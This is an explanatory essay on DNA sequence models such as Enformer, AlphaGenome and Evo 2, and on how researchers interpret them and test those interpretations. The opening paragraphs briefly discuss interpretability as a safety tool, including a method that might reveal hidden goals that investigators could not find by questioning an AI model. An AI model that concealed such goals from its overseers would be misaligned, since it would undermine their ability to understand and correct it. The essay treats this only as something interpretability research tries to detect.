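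A related objection, made in the 2022 essay *The limited upside of interpretability*, is that the fastest way to predict exactly what a complex AI system will do in some environment may be to run it there. Simplified models could reliably predict only broad features of its behaviour. A commenter replied that broad predictions may be enough for safety. Nobody can predict every move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win.

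Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, has moved towards a similar position. He said in 2025 that he no longer expected researchers to understand large models almost completely, but that partial understanding could still be valuable as one safeguard among several. Later that year, his team proposed choosing concrete problems and checking whether a method that looks inside the model solves them better than a simpler method does. By that standard, sparse autoencoders failed at detecting harmful requests. The Jacobian lens would succeed if it exposed hidden goals that investigators could not find as easily by questioning the model.

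## DNA sequence models: where the two kinds of prediction meet

Researchers also train neural networks on DNA, sometimes with the methods used to train language models. A polygenic score has a weight for each variant but doesn't include what the variant does in a cell. A DNA sequence model takes the DNA letters as input and predicts a molecular quantity, such as how much RNA a cell makes from a gene. Researchers can run the model on both versions of a variant, and the difference between the outputs is the predicted effect of the variant.

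If such forecasts were reliable, they could supply much of what an association study leaves out. The table compares a polygenic score with three well-known sequence models.

| | Polygenic score | Enformer and AlphaGenome | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Letter counts at chosen variants | 200,000 letters (Enformer) or 1 million (AlphaGenome) | Up to 1 million letters |
| Fitted to | The traits of many people | Laboratory measurements along the human and mouse genomes | DNA from many species |
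| Output | A forecast of a trait | Molecular activity along the DNA | The probability of the DNA sequence |
| Can it score a variant nobody has carried? | No | Yes | Yes |

### Enformer and AlphaGenome

Laboratories can measure many kinds of activity along a genome, such as where a given protein binds or where the DNA is open enough for proteins to reach it. Each experiment produces a *track*, a row of numbers giving the activity at each position in one type of cell. Enformer, published in 2021, predicts thousands of tracks from about 200,000 letters of DNA, with one value for every 128 letters. Its predecessor, Basenji2, used only about 55,000 letters, according to *Base-pair resolution conservation data improves cell type specific sequence-to-expression prediction*.

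Brandes (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Genetics*, reports that Enformer mostly relies on DNA near the start of a gene and makes little use of more distant DNA, although a wider window should help with distant enhancers.

*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger model from Google DeepMind. The model takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 human tracks, some with a separate value for each letter. The team first trained networks to reproduce measured tracks on three-quarters of the *reference genome*, the standard human sequence used for comparison, and tested them on the rest. The team then trained the final network to imitate a group of others on DNA with random changes. Leaving out the random changes made the final network worse at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a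 gene's activity.

AlphaGenome matched or beat the best outside model on 25 of 26 tests of variant effects. Several of these tests used variants that fine-mapping had linked to gene activity in human tissue samples. AlphaGenome predicted whether such a variant raises or lowers activity with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Borzoi, the best earlier model. When the team kept only predictions strong enough to be right 90% of the time, AlphaGenome had predictions for 41% of the variants and Borzoi for 19%.

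The model is much weaker at predicting the size of an effect. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the observed effects, but only 0.10 when the team compared sizes without direction. It was moderately good at distinguishing probably causal variants from others at similar distances from a gene, with an AUC of 0.68. A second model trained on AlphaGenome's outputs raised the AUC to 0.75.

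Avsec and colleagues then applied AlphaGenome to 18,537 credible sets of candidate variants from association studies. At a threshold that had given 80% accuracy on the tissue data, the model predicted a direction of effect on a gene for at least one variant in 49% of the sets. That fell to 11% when the team weighted each variant by its probability of being causal. Other researchers have begun to combine the two methods. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis*, for example, fine-mapped associations with this inflammatory disease of the spine, then ran AlphaGenome on both versions of five likely causal variants.

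AlphaGenome can also suggest how a variant works. In some patients with a type of leukaemia, a small insertion 7,500 letters from the gene *TAL1* makes the gene overactive. The model predicted this increase, along with chemical changes typical of a new enhancer. To find out which letters mattered, the team changed them one at a time in the computer and recorded the effect on the prediction, a method called *in silico mutagenesis*. The important letters formed a *motif*, a short pattern that a protein binds to. The protein was MYB, a *transcription factor*, which raises or lowers the activity of genes by binding to DNA. An earlier laboratory study had identified MYB at the same site.

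Avsec and colleagues acknowledge that the model still has trouble with regulatory DNA more than 100,000 letters from a gene. *IRX5*, one of the genes that the *FTO* obesity variant acts on, is about 1.2 million letters from the variant, beyond the model's window.

### Evo 2 and the probability of a sequence

Evo 2 learns from DNA alone, without laboratory measurements. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained its larger version, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. It learns to predict the next letter of DNA, much as a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Training began with stretches of 8,192 letters, mostly in and around genes, and later extended them to a million.

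To score a variant, researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two versions of the sequence:

score = ln P(DNA with the variant) − ln P(DNA without it)

If the variant makes the sequence 20 times less probable, the score is ln(1/20), or about −3.0. A low score suggests harm because natural selection tends to remove harmful changes, so sequences containing them are rare in surviving genomes.

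The probabilities reflect basic rules of genetics that nobody labelled in the training data. They drop sharply when a mutation disrupts the three letters that mark the start of a gene. Within genes, they follow the three-letter code for proteins. The model also distinguishes organisms that use different codes for "stop". To do this for ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, it needed 4,000 to 8,000 letters of surrounding DNA.

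Evo 2's ability to predict the effects of mutations depends heavily on which genomes it was trained on. Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of the training data. The model's scores for proteins from human viruses had no correlation with the measured effects of mutations.

Evo 2 does well on human variants. ScienceBlog reports that a classifier built on its internal activity reached an AUC of 0.95 on a test set of variants in *BRCA1*, a gene in which some mutations cause breast cancer. Brandes rates Evo 2 close to the best models for predicting harmful variants, but he finds GPN-MSA, which also receives matching DNA from other species, more accurate and robust.

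A low probability is only indirect evidence of disease. A variant that raises the risk of an illness in old age may have little effect on how many children people have, so selection will have left little trace of it. Brandes says that models trained on protein sequences can make good predictions by memorising how species are related, and that their predictions of variant effects eventually got worse as the models got larger. Evo 2's score doesn't identify the tissue in which a variant acts or the gene whose activity it changes.

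### Right about genes and wrong about people

In 2023, two teams tested whether sequence models could predict differences in gene activity between people. Connie Huang and colleagues tested four models, including Enformer, on the genomes of more than 400 people, using other researchers' measurements from blood-derived cells. Alexander Sasse and colleagues tested Enformer on 839 people, using measurements from brain tissue.

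The models were good at predicting which genes are more active than others but poor at predicting which people have more activity in a given gene, and they often got the direction wrong. Sasse and colleagues found that, for about a third of the genes where Enformer's predictions were clearly correlated with the differences between people, those with higher predicted activity tended to have lower actual activity.

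An invented example shows how a model can do both. Each number is the activity of a gene in arbitrary units.

| Gene | Anna, measured | Ben, measured | Anna, predicted | Ben, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 90 | 95 | 105 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

For both people, the model ranks the three genes correctly and predicts every value closely. But for every gene, it predicts higher activity in the wrong person. This mistake would barely affect the score on a test across genes, because activity here differs a hundredfold between genes but by at most 20% between people.

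Training on the reference genome encourages this pattern. The reference genome contains one version of each gene, so the model learns by comparing genes that differ at thousands of positions and never learns what happens when a single letter changes within the same gene. It may learn that a protein binds at a certain motif without learning whether the protein raises or lowers activity in that setting.

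A simpler kind of model predicts these differences between people better. PrediXcan, for example, is in effect a polygenic score for gene activity. Researchers fit it to people's variants and measured gene activity, so it can predict from a variant near the causal one. But as Brandes points out, it can't score variants that were absent from its training data.

Training a sequence model on individual people's genomes helps only partly. In 2024, Ruchir Rastogi and colleagues trained Enformer this way. It then predicted the activity of its training genes in new people about as well as linear models do. Its predictions for other genes did not improve, which suggests that it had mostly learned the effects of particular variants rather than a general rule for how DNA letters affect gene activity.

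AlphaGenome's better predictions of direction might narrow the gap. Suppose that many independent variants affect a gene equally, and that a model predicts a direction for 41% of them, is right 90% of the time and ignores the rest. The correlation between its forecasts and the true genetic differences between people would be

(2 × 0.90 − 1) × √0.41 ≈ 0.51

That would be a large improvement on the 2023 results, but fine-mapped variants have relatively clear effects, so the model may do worse on other variants. Avsec and colleagues describe prediction on personal genomes as a known weakness of such models, and they had not tested AlphaGenome on it when they published, so their results don't show that the gap has closed.

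### Simple forecasts of what happens when a gene is changed

Other models learn from the activity of thousands of genes in millions of individual cells. Their developers hope to predict how a cell will respond when researchers switch a gene on or off. When a model is fitted to undisturbed cells, its training data provide little direct evidence about the effects of such interventions.

In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple rules. One test used an experiment in which researchers had raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. For a pair, the simple rule just adds the separate effects:

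change from A and B together = change from A + change from B

If raising gene A's activity increases a third gene's activity by 2 units and raising gene B's lowers it by 0.5, the forecast for raising both is an increase of 1.5. This rule assumes that genes never interact, yet it had a lower error than every deep-learning model tested. For genes not altered in the training data, none of the deep-learning models consistently beat a linear model or a forecast of the average response.

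In a reply later that year, Henry Miller and colleagues argued that common measures of error make the average response look like a better prediction than it is. Most genes barely respond to any given change, so a prediction can score well while missing the few that respond strongly. Using measures designed to correct for this, they found that deep models do outperform uninformative baselines such as the average.

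Miller and colleagues make a good point about the measures, but a model that is supposed to represent how genes control one another should easily predict better than an average response does. Posner and colleagues cite a study that offers some evidence about why the models struggle. In two of them, Geneformer and scGPT, the patterns of attention reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control which. Two genes can be active together because a third controls both, so these patterns are a poor guide to what happens when a laboratory switches one gene off.

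### Biological features inside Evo 2

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have examined Evo 2 for the biology it may have learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of the model's layer 26, then had to work out what each component the autoencoders found responded to.

*Contrastive search*, which Mukherjee explains in a blog post, is one way to match a component to a known feature. Researchers average each component's activity over DNA that codes for proteins, then subtract its average over DNA that doesn't. For example, a component that responds to any DNA from the bacterium *E. coli* might average 5.0 in both, so the difference would be zero and researchers would ignore it. A component that averages 2.0 in coding DNA and 0.1 elsewhere would have a difference of 1.9, making it a candidate for a component that detects coding DNA.

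The candidate then needs testing on other DNA. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays components across 100 bacterial genomes and ranks them by how accurately they identify known features. Its measure, the F1 score, combines two shares:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the component's responses that fall in the right places, and recall is the share of the right places where it responds. If precision is 90% and recall is 60%, F1 is 0.72.

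The matches include the binding sites of transcription factors and the boundaries of *exons*, the parts of a gene that remain in the final RNA. Components that marked exons and their boundaries in human DNA also marked them in a stretch of woolly mammoth DNA. Another component responded most strongly just after mutations that shift how a gene is read in groups of three letters.

Brixi and colleagues wrote in their preprint that Evo 2 "autonomously learns" such features. In the version published in *Nature*, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), they wrote more cautiously that the model learns representations "associated with" these features. As with a linear probe, an association doesn't show that the model uses the component. To test whether it does, researchers would have to suppress the component, as they did with the Texas components in a language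 model.

An outside test found that one match was less general than it had seemed. Component f/19746 responds to *prophages*, viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, reports that the component responded cleanly to them in some genomes but was noisy or responded in the wrong places in others. Averaged over the test genomes, its predictions had a correlation of 0.636 with the correct labels, compared with 0.680 for an ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's activity. The small gap is impressive for a component that emerged without labels. But a simple classifier still works better when people already know what they are looking for, as it does with harmful requests to language models.

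Goodfire has since used such classifiers to explain individual variants. It describes small models that use Evo 2's activity to predict whether a variant is harmful and which biological features it disrupts. A geneticist could use the predicted features to decide what to test.

### Five explanations of the same prediction

Known features make good test cases because researchers can check the answer. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) argue in *Position* that geneticists seldom run such checks systematically. They surveyed 3,575 papers that used interpretability methods in genomics. A language model extracted the data, and a person checked 100 of the papers. Only one method was used in 86% of the studies. In nearly half, researchers relied on visual inspection to judge whether the results seemed right, and most papers reported only one to three successful examples.

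Zhou and colleagues then ran their own test on three DNA models: DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3. They trained each one to predict whether each of five transcription factors binds to a stretch of DNA. They then scored the importance of each DNA letter with five methods, including integrated gradients and in silico mutagenesis.

The methods often disagreed about the same prediction. The highest average rank correlation between any two methods was 0.37, and one pair had a correlation of about zero. They agreed more on the most important letters, where the two most similar methods shared about 13 of their top 20 positions.

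Next, they masked the letters in order of importance and watched the model's output. If an explanation is faithful, masking the first few letters should quickly lower the predicted chance of binding. In their example for the factor CTCF, which has a long, distinctive motif, in silico mutagenesis produced the fastest drop. For SP1 and TBP, the predicted chance stayed high through most of the masking, whichever method had ranked the letters.

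That result may be due more to the models than to the methods. SP1 tends to bind where the DNA is rich in G and C, and TBP where it is rich in A and T, so a model could predict binding fairly well from the overall mix of letters, without using the motif. No small group of letters would then be decisive, and a map of important positions would be the wrong way to explain the model's predictions. Heavily masked DNA is also unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output for it may be hard to interpret.

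Finally, Zhou and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring stretch of DNA overlapped the factor's known binding site. An overlap score of 1 means the two overlap perfectly.

| Factor | Why they chose it | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif | Above 0.5 |
| MAX | Expected to be easy | 0.2–0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short, variable motif | 0.2–0.4 for most methods |
| SP1 | Binds in DNA rich in G and C | Near 0 |
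| TBP | Binds in DNA rich in A and T | Near 0 |

These figures are for Nucleotide Transformer v3. A researcher could still have found a few sequences where the map closely matched the site and published those.

A low overlap can mean that the method misread a model that does use the motif, or that the model doesn't use the motif and the method read it correctly. Only the first is a failure of interpretability, and this test alone can't distinguish them. Zhou and colleagues didn't test Enformer, AlphaGenome or Evo 2, so the results don't show that the *TAL1* explanation is wrong.

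They recommend that researchers apply at least three different methods, compare each with random scores and report results for every test case. They advise stopping if the methods strongly disagree. Strong disagreement is a sensible warning sign, but agreement would not prove much, because related methods can share a flaw, and all of them could agree on a faithful account of a model that relies on the wrong thing.

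### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that develops AI for brain diseases, announced that they had found a new kind of marker for Alzheimer's disease by inspecting a model. The model, Pleiades, had learned to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's from other people by analysing fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. The companies said its predictions relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which researchers had not previously used as a marker for the disease.

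The idea is plausible, because enzymes cut up the DNA of dying cells, and disease could change which cells die or how the enzymes cut. But fragment lengths also depend on how a clinic handles blood. If a sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and add long pieces of DNA. If the patients' samples come from different clinics than the comparison group's, a model could learn to detect differences in handling instead of disease, much as the networks for knee X-rays picked up traces of the clinic.

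The companies that built and inspected the model announced the finding, and it still needs independent confirmation. The test would be fairly simple and wouldn't require the model. Another laboratory could measure fragment lengths in new patients and healthy people of the same age, process all the blood in the same way and hide the diagnoses from the people doing the measuring. A clear difference would make fragment length a useful predictor, but it would not show what causes the fragments to differ or whether the same process damages the brain.

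### From a component to a mechanism

Learning about a biological mechanism from a component inside a model takes three steps. First, researchers must show that the component affects the model's predictions. Then they need a hypothesis about which molecule in the cell does what. Finally, they must change that molecule or its DNA in the laboratory and observe the expected result.

Each step can fail even if the previous one succeeds. Watson notes that when researchers use interpretability to discover mechanisms, they assume the model has found a true signal. The masking tests for SP1 and TBP cast doubt on that assumption in some cases. Gelens and colleagues also warn that a hypothesis can fit all the existing data and still be wrong.

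| Work | Reading of the model | Hypothesis about cells | Laboratory intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components in Evo 2 | Matches with known features | Mostly already known | None on the matched features |
| AlphaGenome at *TAL1* | Effect of changing each letter | MYB and a second protein bind near the insertion | Earlier experiments, for MYB only |
| Zhou and colleagues | Tests of whether readings are faithful | None | None |
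| Alzheimer's marker | The companies' analysis | Fragment lengths change with the disease | None |
| Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | None | None | Existing experiments, used to test forecasts |

The table omits the personal-genome tests because they compare forecasts with natural differences between people. They supply none of the three steps, but they show where a model's forecasts are too poor to be a promising source of hypotheses.

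Evo 2's developers also used it, guided by other models, to write new DNA with chosen patterns of open and closed regions, and laboratory experiments confirmed the patterns. The combined system can therefore produce DNA that behaves as intended, but the experiments don't show which of Evo 2's components were responsible or whether those components correspond to steps in a cell.

The *TAL1* example comes closest to completing the chain with something new. AlphaGenome's predictions depended on the MYB motif and on a second motif nearby, which resembles the binding sites of the ETS family of proteins. The second motif, whose function is still unknown, affected the predicted activity of *TAL1* only when the leukaemia insertion was present.

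A laboratory could test whether the second motif matters in cells by editing it in leukaemia cells that carry the insertion, while leaving the MYB site intact. If *TAL1* became less active, that would be good evidence that it does. Researchers would still have to identify the protein that binds there, for instance by removing candidates one at a time. If editing the motif had no effect, the model might have learned a motif that often occurs near active enhancers without contributing to them.

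Claussnitzer and colleagues made this kind of edit for the *FTO* variant in 2015, without using a neural network to identify which letter to change. Such experiments remain rare in work on interpretability. Of the papers Zhou and colleagues surveyed, only 2.8%, or about 100, included a laboratory experiment to check the method's findings.
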